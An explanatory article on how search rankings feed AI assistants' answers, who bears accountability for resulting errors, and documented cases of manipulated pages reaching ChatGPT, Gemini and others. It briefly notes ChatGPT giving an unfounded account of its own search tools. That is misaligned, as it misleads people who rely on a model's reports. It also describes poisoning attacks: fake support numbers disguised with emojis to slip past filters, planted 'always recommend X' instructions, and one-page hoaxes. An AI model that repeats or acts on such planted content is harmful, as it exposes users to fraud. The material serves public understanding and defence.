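# Who is accountable when AI assistants repeat a search engine's ranking failures

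## How a search engine's ranking reaches an assistant's answer

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, answers questions in its own words using a language model, a program that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text. A model's training stops at some date, so on its own it lacks later news and may give an old price or phone number. Developers, the companies that build and offer assistants, therefore let the model search the web and write from the results. Engineers call fetching the documents *retrieval* and basing the answer on them *grounding*. Search engines now use the same method on their own results pages. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites Google's figure that more than two billion people see the summaries it places above its links.

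The pages an assistant reads come from a search provider, the company that indexes and ranks them. The provider may be the assistant's developer or another firm. Many people want their page to rank first, including spammers, fraudsters and propagandists.

Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and a passenger asks an assistant for the airline's customer service number. The assistant gives a number with a link beside it. A fraudster put that number on a page made to look like the airline's help desk. The person who answers works for the fraudster and asks for card details to "process the refund." Real cases much like this exist.

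### From question to answer

Six steps lie between the passenger's question and the fraudster's number. When Gemini uses Google Search, Google controls all six because it owns both. Other developers send at least some queries to outside search providers. For example, ChatGPT's business and university workspaces may query Microsoft's Bing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*. In these cases, control passes to the search provider when the developer sends a query, and returns to the developer when the provider sends back a ranked list.

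The model first produces either an answer or a request to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for businesses that build on the Claude model, Claude searches when a request depends on recent events, current prices or facts about an organisation that may have changed, and answers directly from settled knowledge. By this rule, Claude should search when asked for an organisation's phone number. The model's developer controls this step, though a business that builds on Claude can encourage or discourage searching, and a ChatGPT user can select a search from a menu. If the model skips the search and gives a wrong number from its training, the search engine's ranking did not cause the error.

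Next the model writes the query. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question into one or more narrower queries before it contacts an outside provider. A question about the latest cancer drugs aimed at a protein called CCR8 might become "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After reviewing the results, ChatGPT may send a more specific query to a different provider. Google calls its version query fan-out. In its example, a question about a weedy lawn becomes separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free methods and prevention.

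So the search provider ranks pages for words that the developer chose and the user never typed, and the wording can affect the answer's sources. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put 30 questions and paraphrases of them to seven OpenAI and Google models. With the Gemini models, every paraphrase changed which websites the answer cited. The test is small, and a different website is not necessarily a worse one. But a search for the airline's "customer service number" may well bring up the airline's own site, while a search for "cancelled flight refund live agent phone" may bring up pages of a kind that only fraudsters write.

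The search provider then returns its ranked list. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes each entry as containing a web address, a title, a snippet (the short summary shown on results pages) and sometimes the text of the page. To make the list, a search engine copies web pages into an index ahead of time, finds those that match the query, and orders them by a score. The score is based on signals such as how well the page's words fit the query, which other sites link to it, how good the content seems, and how long visitors stay.

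These signals are only proxies for reliability, and a determined fraudster can fake many of them by repeating the right phrases, buying links or posting invented reviews. The reward is attention, which goes mostly to the first results. Search engine optimization (SEO) is the trade of making pages rank higher. Much of it is honest, and search engines use spam filters against the rest.

An outside developer cannot change this scoring but can add its own. OpenAI runs its own web crawler and states that ChatGPT ranks search results by multiple factors, so a page may pass through two companies' rankings before the model reads it. Google states that its AI features rely on its core Search ranking systems to find pages. Yet Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for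 the same query. They infer that Google selects sources for its summaries by a separate mechanism. Query fan-out could explain much of the gap without a separate mechanism, because a page that ranks for a reworded query may not rank for the original.

Once the search results arrive, the developer again has control over what the model reads. Anthropic's basic search tool puts every result into the text that the model works from, while in newer versions the model first writes code to filter the results. A business that builds on Claude can also limit the search to listed domains, so an airline could restrict its chatbot to the airline's site. Websites also limit what a model can read. Because of paywalls and blocks on automated copying, Chen and colleagues could get only a snippet for about 30% of the ordinary results they collected. A model that has only a snippet from a fake help desk has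 little information for judging whether the help desk is real.

Finally, the model writes the answer, and the assistant adds citations that link parts of the answer to web addresses. Google notes in its instructions that a business building its own product on Gemini and Google Search can choose how to display those links. The cited pages do not always support the answer. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews they collected into 98,020 individual claims and found that 11.0% were unsupported. Of all the claims, 4.1% conflicted with the cited pages, and 7.0% had no counterpart in the text the researchers could retrieve, though paywalls may account for some of those. The other 89% matter more for the passenger, because an assistant that copies its sources accurately will also copy a fraudster's number.

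### Names for the failures

A *ranking failure* occurs when a search system places a false, fraudulent or spam page where a reliable one should be, as when a fake airline help desk appears above the airline's own contact page. A *synthesis failure* occurs when the model states something the retrieved pages do not contain, as when the airline's page gives the right number but the model swaps two digits. A passenger cannot tell which failure occurred, because both produce a wrong number with a link beside it.

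Sometimes the search engine has no good pages to rank. A *data void* is a query for which few reliable pages exist, so whoever publishes on it easily ranks high. If the airline publishes no phone number for refunds, a search for one may find only fraudsters' pages, and reordering them would not help.

*Generative engine optimization* (GEO) means shaping web content so that assistants mention or recommend it. It can be honest, as when an airline puts its phone number in plain text at the top of its contact page, or deceptive, as when a fraudster posts a fake number across forums and review sites. Wen and colleagues see nothing inherently harmful in a hypothetical retailer hiring a GEO firm so that its products come up when someone asks for the best office chair. They draw the line at truthfulness. Honest practitioners state facts clearly and add real citations, while malicious ones invent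 statistics and endorsements or plant instructions for the model, such as "always recommend X". Google's spam policy restricts content by purpose and volume, forbidding separate pages for every variation of a query when the main aim is to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

### Why the answer does more damage than the list

If the fake help desk comes first in an ordinary list of links, the passenger still sees the results below it. These may include the airline's own site with a different number in the snippet, which would warn the passenger that something is wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) count among the strengths of a results page that users can see whether sources agree and can judge a source by its publisher. An assistant reduces the list to one number, so the passenger can't see that the sources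 disagree.

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's results page with AI-generated answers across 11,000 queries. The results page showed nine or ten links, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search cited a median of three sources. That model's answers also had 40% fewer tentative words such as "perhaps" when it searched than when it did not, so an answer that draws on search sounds more certain, whatever the search found. Google's AI Overviews had 60% fewer of these words than the model without search.

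The passenger could still click the link and check, but few people do. Agarwal and Sen recruited more than 1,000 people in early 2026 and randomly gave them Google Search with or without AI Overviews for two weeks. Where an overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results fell by 39.8%, and links inside the overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks. People may click less because they already have what they came for, but someone given a wrong phone number also sees no reason to click, so the error goes unchecked. A summary can also influence people even when ordinary results are listed below it. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people viewed mock results pages on public controversies. Those who saw an AI summary ended up closer to its stance than those who saw none.

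Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans the same information as either AI output or ordinary search results, and on average people trusted the AI version less. That wariness would offer some protection, but reference links raised trust in the AI version, and broken or invented links raised it just as much as working ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that even randomly chosen citations raised trust, and that people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who often use AI search trusted it more, and they are the most likely to ask an assistant for a phone number. The AI and search groups read identical text, so the experiment did not test what happens when competing results are missing.

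Putting the results back seems to help. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people who saw search results alongside a model's output were better at spotting its errors, but they also rated the system lower, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave the results out. In May, after Agarwal and Sen had recruited their participants, Google took a small step in the other direction by announcing changes to make links in its AI answers easier to find (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*).

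### Three meanings of "accountable"

The question of who is accountable for the passenger's loss combines three questions: who caused the error, who could have prevented it at reasonable cost, and who is legally liable for it.

Several parties can cause the same error. The passenger would not have made that call if the fraudster had not published the page, the search provider had not ranked it, or the assistant had not repeated it. Which parties contributed depends on the type of failure. If the model swapped two digits of the right number, the fraudster and the search provider played no part. If the airline left a data void, it also contributed.

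Legal economists look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the harm with the least effort. There is a strong case that this is the search provider, because it sees spam across its whole index and one correction protects everyone who relies on its ranking. But the developer can still have the assistant check a result before repeating it. Chen and colleagues distinguish retrieving a manipulated page from endorsing it, and an assistant can retrieve a page without endorsing it, for example by running another search to compare the number with the airline's own site. Anthropic charges businesses $10 per 1,000 searches and Google charges $14, so the extra check costs roughly a cent, plus the cost of processing the text. That is little for one phone number but adds up across every question an assistant receives, which is a reason to reserve the check for answers where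 an error is expensive.

The passenger could also have checked, and Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* tells users to check important information in more than one place. But that seems a weak reason to blame the passenger, who cannot see what the assistant left out and had no sign that anything was wrong.

Legal responsibility depends on the country and on how a court classifies the assistant. In the European Union, for example, online search falls under the Digital Services Act, which concerns the continuing oversight of content that others publish, while the AI Act works more like a product safety law. *From "Googling" to "Asking ChatGPT"* (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025) argues that assistants that search fall partly under each. Legal liability need not match blame or the ability to prevent the harm. The fraudster, who bears most of the blame, may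 be impossible to find, and the company that could have stopped the fraud for a cent may owe the passenger nothing.

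## Finding out which search system an assistant uses

To judge whether a search provider could have stopped the fraud, an investigator needs to know which provider ranked the page. The assistant's answer seldom shows this, since its citations link to the page and not to the search engine that found it. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI may each have indexed the fake help desk's page, though perhaps only one of them ranked it high enough for the model to read.

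### What the companies disclose

For some assistants the question is easy. Gemini and AI Overviews use Google's own search, and Microsoft's Copilot uses Microsoft's.

It is harder to find out which search system ChatGPT used. According to OpenAI's consumer help page, *ChatGPT Search*, the assistant "sometimes partners with other search providers", but a general help page can't show which provider handled one passenger's question. *ChatGPT Search* also explains that the assistant may send a provider the user's approximate location and, if the user has turned on memory, may use facts from earlier conversations to rewrite the query. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for restaurants they would like, and the query becomes "good vegan restaurants San Francisco." An investigator who repeats the passenger's question from another account may therefore send a different query and get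 a different list.

The search provider also varies by product. ChatGPT's business and university workspaces may query Bing, but OpenAI says its healthcare workspaces do not. In some restricted workspaces, ChatGPT reads cached results (copies from an earlier date) instead of searching live, so a fraudster's page could reach a user after the search engine has removed it.

Microsoft discloses more about its side. In June 2026 it launched Web IQ, a grounding API, which is a paid service that sends search results or passages to another company's assistant. Microsoft's launch post, *Grounding at scale*, states that the same infrastructure already powers Copilot and ChatGPT. Any Azure customer outside China can now apply to use Web IQ, at $7 per 1,000 web searches.

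Web IQ uses Bing's index, but it can return passages instead of whole documents. Microsoft's software converts text into embeddings, long lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings. It then finds passages whose embeddings are close to the query's and returns the most useful ones with their source and some surrounding context. Microsoft says it does this because a person can skip past a poorly ranked link to a better one, but a model tends to reason from the text it receives even when that text is incomplete or stale.

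When a search system returns an ordinary list of results, the developer decides how much of each page the model reads, but with Web IQ, Microsoft may choose the sentence as well as the page. If Web IQ returns only the fake help desk's phone number and a line of surrounding text, the model can't see the spelling mistakes or odd layout that might have exposed the fraud.

Microsoft also describes features that bear on what it could have prevented. Web IQ ranks credible health sources above forums and blogs for health questions, so Microsoft can favour reliable kinds of source. Its database of 207.5 million places with phone numbers might have given the passenger the airline's real number without any ranking of web pages. Customers can limit Web IQ to approved sites. Some customers in regulated industries can also choose "Zero Query Logging", which protects privacy but presumably leaves Microsoft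 with no record of the query to show an investigator.

Anthropic added Brave Search, which has its own index, to its public list of subcontractors in March 2025. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Yahoo's assistant Scout uses Microsoft's grounding service, and that Brave began selling its own as an independent alternative in August 2025. Perplexity's search supplier is less clear. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) lists Perplexity among the customers of SerpApi, a company that sells scraped Google results. The list comes from another news site, and buying from SerpApi does not prove that Perplexity's answers depend on it.

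### What Peec AI found in ChatGPT's data

The most detailed account of ChatGPT's suppliers comes from Peec AI, which sells software for tracking how often assistants mention a brand. Rudzki published its findings in September 2026 in *ChatGPT built its own search index*. While ChatGPT writes an answer, OpenAI's servers stream data to the user's browser, where a user with some technical skill can read it. From 21 May to 21 July 2026, this data included a field called "result_source" with one of four values: Labrador, Bright, Oxylabs or SERP (short for "search engine results page").

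Rudzki identifies Labrador as OpenAI's own family of indexes for material such as news, PDFs, legal documents and shopping, and the other three as scraping services. He adds more suppliers from later data streams and public statements, for a total of at least eight besides OpenAI.

| Channel | What it supplies, according to Rudzki | Whose ranking is probably involved |
|---|---|---|
| Labrador | OpenAI's own indexes | OpenAI's |
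| Bright | Google's web results and Google Maps listings | Google's |
| Oxylabs | Google results for news | Google's |
| SERP | News and local results from an unnamed engine | Unknown |
| Yelp and TripAdvisor | Local listings | Each site's own |
| b1 | Business websites and Facebook pages | Unknown |
| b3 | Google Maps listings | Google's |
| Web IQ | Web passages | Microsoft's |

Bing also appears as a source in the streams from Deep Research, ChatGPT's mode for longer reports. Peec AI describes Yelp and TripAdvisor as licensed partners, so a fake number for an airline could in principle reach ChatGPT through a licensing contract, scraping or OpenAI's own crawler.

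OpenAI chose the field names, but Peec interpreted them. Rudzki thinks "Bright" is very likely the scraping company Bright Data, and he calls b1 and b3 "internal", so they may not be outside companies. A label shows which channel delivered a result, but not how many answers each channel supplied, which result the model relied on, or what agreement is behind the channel. The field disappeared in July, so evidence about later months is more indirect.

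Peec also has a commercial interest, because a tracking tool becomes more useful the more complicated ChatGPT's supply of search results looks. Rudzki advises companies to stop treating their visibility in Bing as a guide to that in ChatGPT. Still, anyone who saved their ChatGPT traffic in those two months can check whether the field was there.

The evidence that OpenAI has a substantial index of its own seems good, though some of it is circumstantial. A colleague of Rudzki's published a test site with a billion pages, and by early September ChatGPT's crawler had fetched 6 million of them, at about 35,000 requests an hour. OpenAI might be collecting the pages for an index or for training. Rudzki's team also asked ChatGPT in lockdown mode, which cannot open live pages, for the latest homepages of several search-industry news sites. ChatGPT could still answer, so somebody had stored the pages.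 Rudzki concludes that OpenAI stored them, though a supplier's copies would give the same result.

It is also hard to tell which search system ChatGPT uses because the system may differ between chats. In mid-August Rudzki saw a shopping experiment named "prefer-index-over-serp-v3" that affected 8% of chats. OpenAI seems to have been testing its own product index on a fraction of users while the rest got scraped results. Two people who asked for the same office chair in the same minute could get answers based on different companies' rankings.

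### Testing an assistant from outside

People who cannot see a company's contracts can still test which search system its assistant uses. The best-known method is to plant an invented word on a web page. PPC Land reports two such tests from the summer of 2025. Abhishek Iyer, a former Google search engineer, published a page that defined "myshkalapatnaik", and the marketing site Backlinko did the same for "NexorbalOptimization". Both used robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers where they may go, to admit only Google's crawler. Once Google had indexed the pages, the testers asked assistants what the words meant.

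The paid version of ChatGPT described both words, but the free version described neither. Claude also found neither, which fits Anthropic's use of Brave. Perplexity found Backlinko's word but not Iyer's. According to Practical Ecommerce, Iyer also searched Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex for his word and found nothing, while ChatGPT repeated his definition verbatim.

The tests are strong evidence that Google's index supplied paid ChatGPT with these two pages in mid-2025, but PPC Land goes too far in calling them conclusive. A robots.txt file is only a request, and a crawler that ignores it could have read the pages. The tests also cannot show whether the results were licensed or scraped, since the pages would come through Google's index either way. Failure to find the word is even weaker evidence, because the assistant may not have searched, or may have searched for something slightly different.

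The method also has a deeper limit, because an invented word is a data void with only one page to find. An assistant that searches its own index first and buys Google's results only when that index has nothing would look dependent on Google, even if it answered almost every ordinary question, including the passenger's, from its own index.

Asking the assistant is not a reliable way to identify its search system. In a similar test by the search consultant Aleyda Solís, ChatGPT said it had used "a cached snippet via web search". A model can write a plausible account of its own tools without having any record of them, so its explanation is at most a lead to check.

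Site owners can also watch for the search itself. Google Search Console shows owners how their pages perform in Google's results. Malte Landwehr of Peec picked a website with no visitors from search and, on chosen days, asked only ChatGPT about it. Rudzki reports that Search Console showed a spike on those days. This method can detect a live query, and it is more recent than the invented-word tests. But it does not reveal who sent the query, which could have been OpenAI or a scraping company working for it, and it does not show that Google's results influenced the answer. It also needs an obscure site, because a page such as an airline's contact page gets so many searches every day that one more from an assistant would not stand out.

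The third method compares the websites an assistant cites with the top results of each search engine. Iyer found that the overlap between ChatGPT's sources and Google's results reached 100%, and that the overlap with Bing's was much lower. High overlap suggests that an assistant uses an engine, but engines share many results on popular subjects. Low overlap is even weaker evidence that it doesn't. Xu and colleagues found that Google's AI Overviews often cite websites that are missing from Google's first page for the same query, and query fan-out may explain why. An overlap test would count those citations as evidence that AI Overviews don't use Google, although Google supplied all of them.

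Tags in the links are better evidence. Iyer noticed that some web addresses in ChatGPT's answers contained "srsltid", a tag that Google adds to certain links in its results. A page can appear in several search indexes, but a tag like this indicates where the link came from. In a disputed case, it helps to copy the full address from the citation first, because a shortened or cleaned-up link may lose the tag.

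### Why access to Google's results is contested

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified about its search in the US government's antitrust case against Google. According to Rudzki, he said that OpenAI had "significant quality issues" with data from partners other than Google, and that Google refused an offer to work together. OpenAI began building its own index in 2023 and aimed to answer 80% of queries from it. Turley also said that even with full access to Google's index data, OpenAI would need at least five years to learn whether it could answer every query on its own. He had a reason to stress this difficulty, because OpenAI stood to gain if the court made Google share its data. Still, one would expect a company in that position to rely on many suppliers, as Peec describes OpenAI doing.

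In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had already found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, ordered the company to give qualified competitors part of its index and some data on how users interact with results. He also ordered Google to sell them search results. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked him to suspend the data-sharing during the appeal.

The kind of access would affect who is responsible for what the passenger sees. A developer that buys Google's results relies on Google's ranking, so Google would share responsibility for any ranking failure. A developer that receives index data has to rank the pages itself, and is at fault if the fake help desk then comes first.

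A company that is refused access to a search engine's results can scrape them instead. Scrapers send automated searches to Google and disguise them as visits from ordinary people, often through residential proxies, which are networks of home internet connections that hide where a request comes from. Scraping became more attractive in August 2025, when Microsoft closed its older Bing Search APIs and offered a replacement that, according to PPC Land, cost 40% to 483% more.

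Google sued SerpApi, one of the companies that sell such results, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. In *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, Google argues that SerpApi bypasses protections on other people's copyrighted content and overrides websites' choices about who may copy them. In July 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the complaint. According to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, the judge ruled that Google had not plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system operated with the copyright owners' authority.

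Google amended its suit against SerpApi in August, adding details of its licensing terms (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*). The judge dismissed that version in November and gave Google until 30 November to amend it again. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping*, notes that the judge did not rule scraping lawful. The decision concerned whether Google had alleged enough facts under one statute. It leaves open whether scraping breaks a contract or another law, and does not address the liability of an assistant that repeats a false scraped result.

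### Altered results for scrapers

While the lawsuit faltered, Google seems to have found a technical solution. The evidence comes from rank-tracking companies, which check where their clients' websites appear on Google. They scrape millions of results pages, so they notice when the pages change.

Nozzle's *Poisoned Google SERPs* covers about 30 million results pages up to 21 October 2026. For each search phrase, Nozzle listed the sites that usually appeared between 20 August and 9 September. It counted a results page as "poisoned" if fewer than half of those sites remained on either the first or second page. The poisoned share of searches was 0.28% before 13 September and 22.6% after it, with a peak of 43.5% on 30 September. It fell to between 4% and 6% in mid-October and climbed back to 35.7% by 21 October. Press reports from earlier in October give 8.0%, from a version of the study that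 did not yet count altered second pages.

The altered pages look normal, but social sites and forums replace the usual results. Nozzle's companion study, *Google Plays Dumb*, describes a stranger fault in which the results match only part of the query. For example, a search for "easy strawberry jam" returned pages about a television series called *Easy*, under an AI Overview that still gave a jam recipe.

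Google had made no public statement about the swapped results by 19 October, according to *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds* (Rijo, 2026), so its motive has to be inferred. Montti wrote on 14 October in *Google Is Poisoning Search Results For Rank Trackers* (2026) that Google may be trying to deter AI scraping. Schwartz assumes in *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now* (2026) that the targets are AI bots and SerpApi, and that rank trackers are affected unintentionally. *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a second vendor, DemandSphere, found wrong results on about 11% of the pages it collects each day. DemandSphere's founder says outright there that Google does not want AI labs to use its results to answer questions.

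It seems well established that scrapers received wrong pages, since two competitors measured it separately and Nozzle publishes pairs of screenshots. It is less certain that Google meant to deceive them. Both vendors depend on scraping and would rather blame Google than their own collection methods. A search engine might also spend less computation on traffic it distrusts and return cruder results, which would look much the same from outside. But Nozzle found that Google first blocked requests in large numbers and only a week later began returning altered pages to those that got through, which looks more like an escalating defence than a fault.

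For assistants, this risk is still only a possibility, because Nozzle and DemandSphere measured what their own tools received, and the scrapers that supply ChatGPT may evade Google's defences better or worse. If an altered page did reach the passenger's assistant, the airline's own site could be missing from the list, replaced by forum threads, where fraudsters often post fake numbers. An investigator who then typed the same query into Google would see the airline's real contact page at the top. They might conclude that the model had invented the fake number, when the model had copied it from a list that no human searcher saw.

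### What the supply route means for accountability

Responsibility for the ranking is clearest when the developer owns the index. Google controls the ranking behind Gemini, and OpenAI controls the ranking inside Labrador, so neither can blame an outside engine when a manipulated page ranks first. OpenAI's control may be only partial, though. Rudzki believes that it combines its own crawling with ranking signals from other providers. If so, a fraudster who fools Google may also raise a page's rank in OpenAI's index.

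When a developer licenses search results, it shares responsibility with the search provider, and there is usually a record of what each company did. The provider accepts payment for its results, knows that a machine will write answers from them, and can correct a bad ranking for every customer at once. Microsoft also advertises Bing's experience in detecting spam as a reason to trust Web IQ. The developer chose the provider, can exclude sources, and can complain when the results are bad. The contract may assign the loss to one company regardless of what happened, but both can at least establish the facts.

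Scraping weakens the case against the search provider. Google ranks pages for its own visitors. It has not agreed to supply the assistant, earns nothing from the answer and may be trying to keep the scraper out. If the fake help desk also ranks first for ordinary visitors, Google is accountable to them for that ranking failure, and it could have prevented the passenger's loss by fixing it. But it is hard to argue that Google owes accuracy to the customers of a company that takes its results without permission. The developer has knowingly bought results with no guarantee from Google, so it has more reason to check them before repeating them.

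Deliberately altering results would shift some of the blame back to the search engine. A search engine that suspects a scraper can refuse the request, which puts no false information in anyone's answer. If Google instead sends a plausible page with the reliable sites removed, expecting an assistant to read it, it helps create an error that blocking the request would have avoided. The developer would still share the blame, at least after the October reports made the danger public.

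In all these cases, the developer is best placed to determine which route a particular answer took. A complaint to the developer should ask for the query the model wrote, the time, the channel that returned each result, and the text the model received. For two months in 2026, OpenAI's servers sent users' browsers a label identifying the channel, so OpenAI had at least that information when ChatGPT answered. It could display the label beside each citation.

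## Documented cases of manipulated pages reaching answers

Fraudsters, companies and propagandists have all got manipulated pages into assistants' answers, and their motives affect who can stop them. Fraudsters hide their identities and replace pages that disappear, so complaining to them achieves little. A company that ranks its own product first usually does so on its own website, under its own name, and has a reputation to protect.

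### Fraud

The passenger's case closely resembles Dark Sourcery, a campaign of fake support contacts that the security company Vigilance described in September 2026. The researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz built a system to detect such attacks. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that the system found active attacks on 374 well-known brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, United, Airbnb and Wells Fargo. People who asked ChatGPT, Gemini or Google how to cancel a flight or when a bank branch was open could get a fake number. The person who answered sounded professional and offered to do what the caller wanted for far more than the official price. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), a Russian-language report on the same research, adds that some operators demanded card details.

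The attackers filled the web with posts, PDFs, reviews and fake support pages written to suit search engines and assistants, without breaking into any model. According to Globes, thousands of new posts appear every day on government and university websites and on social networks. Search engines tend to trust government and university sites, so a PDF on a university's server probably ranks better than the same PDF on the fraudster's new site. The passenger's case therefore also involves the university, which could stop strangers from posting on its site but loses nothing when an airline's customer calls the wrong number.

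The attackers also put emojis and special characters into the phone numbers to get past filters. A filter that looks for a known fraudulent number as a plain string of digits would miss the altered version, while a language model can still read it as a phone number. This trick looks fairly easy to counter, because either the search provider or the developer could convert unusual characters to ordinary digits before running the filter. Deleting the posts is less effective, since assistants can still draw on copies that survive on archives such as archive.org.

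The researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible", because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. The researchers also contacted some of the impersonated companies. Most replied that nobody had breached their systems, so they were neither responsible for the problem nor able to solve it.

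Google declined to treat the fake numbers as a security flaw, a narrower response than the denial of liability in Globes' headline. The numbers are arguably spam, since Google's spam policy also covers its AI answers, so the researchers may have written to the wrong department. Still, one would expect Google to pass the report to its spam team, and Globes does not mention that it did.

OpenAI's reply is harder to defend. ChatGPT's queries and search systems can differ between users and chats, so nobody outside OpenAI can reliably reproduce an answer. A rule that requires complainants to do so would exclude most complaints of this kind. OpenAI could instead search whatever records it keeps for the reported phone numbers, which are easy to find even when the wording around them changes.

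The impersonated companies cannot edit ChatGPT's answers, as they say, but they can fill the data voids about themselves with clear, current contact pages.

It is not clear how often assistants give out these numbers. The figure of 374 counts brands that attackers targeted, not wrong answers, and NEWSru.co.il reports only that assistants repeat the fake contacts "in some cases". Before Dark Sourcery, Aurascape, another security company, had found scam numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, and Gizmodo points out that con artists have planted such numbers in Google Search for years.

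For *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026), Netcraft, a company that tracks fraudulent websites, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to log in to accounts at several of the world's largest banks and retailers. Of the 2,905 answers, which contained 20,706 links, 1.7% included a malicious link. Perplexity returned the most.

In one Copilot chat, the first link led to a fake Wells Fargo login page made to steal passwords. Microsoft controlled both the ranking and the answer. Another question, "What is the official Kohl's website?", produced a recommendation for a fake shop posing as the department store.

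In its previous round, in 2025, Netcraft found a different fault. Help Net Security's *You can’t trust AI chatbots not to serve you phishing pages* reports that Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family for the login pages of 50 brands, and that 34% of the web addresses they suggested did not belong to the brands. Most of those addresses were unregistered or led to empty pages, so the models had apparently invented them or recalled them wrongly. A fraudster could register an invented address and wait for visitors.

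The 2025 figure of 34% and the 2026 figure of 1.7% are not comparable, because the 2025 test counted any address that the brand did not own, in models that were not browsing the web, while the 2026 test counted links to live malicious sites. But the change in the type of error matters for accountability, because search providers had no part in the addresses that models invented in 2025. In 2026, a search system had to find the fraudsters' existing pages before an assistant could link to them.

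People looking for a shop seem to get bad links more often. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions about 151 brands, including where to buy the brand, whether it shipped abroad and what its regional websites were. Podqi counted a site as risky if it impersonated a real retailer, revived a dead one or sold knockoffs. Such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

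These rates are higher than Netcraft's partly because Podqi used a broader definition and included small brands. Small brands did worst, and questions about regional websites caused more problems than others. Data voids could explain both results, since a small shoe company may have no Polish website for a search to find.

Podqi also recorded what the assistants wrote about the risky sites. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its cases. It could therefore sometimes recognise a risky site from the information available, which suggests that developers could prevent some of these errors without changing the search ranking. Neither Netcraft nor Landymore includes a reply from the developers or says whether anyone fixed the answers.

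Fraudsters also exploit companies that have closed. TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers in June. According to Landymore, these included clones of well-known brands' defunct websites, built to steal bank details. When a shop has closed, there may be no official site to outrank the clone and nobody at the company to complain. Search providers and developers are then the only ones likely to catch the fraud before a shopper does.

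According to OC3D's *AI chatbots help Cryptojackers target PC gamers with malicious downloads*, attackers in a campaign that Microsoft's security team uncovered made fake download sites for free utilities such as CrystalDiskInfo and FurMark, which people with powerful graphics cards are likely to want. The sites appeared both in manipulated search results and in chatbot conversations. The downloads used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency and gave the attackers lasting remote access. TechRadar relays advice to check links from AI as carefully as links from a search engine. That is sensible for users, but the search provider had the better opportunity to catch the sites, because they appeared in its own results.

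### Commerce

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tested how little work it takes to plant a claim. Lily Ray, a search consultant, had told him that a single article anywhere on the web could be enough. He published a post titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, in which he invented a South Dakota championship and ranked himself first. He told Scientific American that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*). Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that Gemini copied his text almost word for word, and that Claude did not repeat it.

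Some early answers included a note that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a line insisting that it was not satire. In *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, an On Point radio interview, he recalls that this seemed to work for a while. If he is right, his own assurance counted as evidence that he was reliable.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. They also objected that nobody asks who the best hot-dog-eating technology journalist is. The objection has some merit, because an invented topic is bound to be a data void, but people often ask assistants about real subjects that only one or two pages cover, such as a small clinic or a new supplement. The assistant can still tell the user when everything it found comes from one personal website, and its developer is the party that can make it do so.

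The false answer lasted for weeks, according to Germain, and Google's answer changed shortly after he contacted the company. By the time Gizmodo checked, Google's answer was that no technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT gave a hypothetical ranking and, when Gizmodo pressed it for real data, called Germain's title fake. Google may have intervened by hand. The BBC's article and the coverage that followed may also have filled the data void, giving the search systems accurate pages to return.

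Either way, the correction covered only that topic. Germain had published a second invented ranking, of traffic police officers who are good at Hula-Hooping. When the Scientific American presenter searched for it during their interview, Google's AI Overview described the imaginary officers as real.

Another attempt to plant a claim failed. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that put herself first, but the assistant she tried still named Germain as champion. Unlike Germain's page, which had no rivals at first, hers had to compete. Germain thinks his claim had more support by then because the BBC and several blogs had mentioned it, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. Mentions apparently helped his claim even when they came from a page that debunked it, which is worrying for journalists who report on hoaxes.

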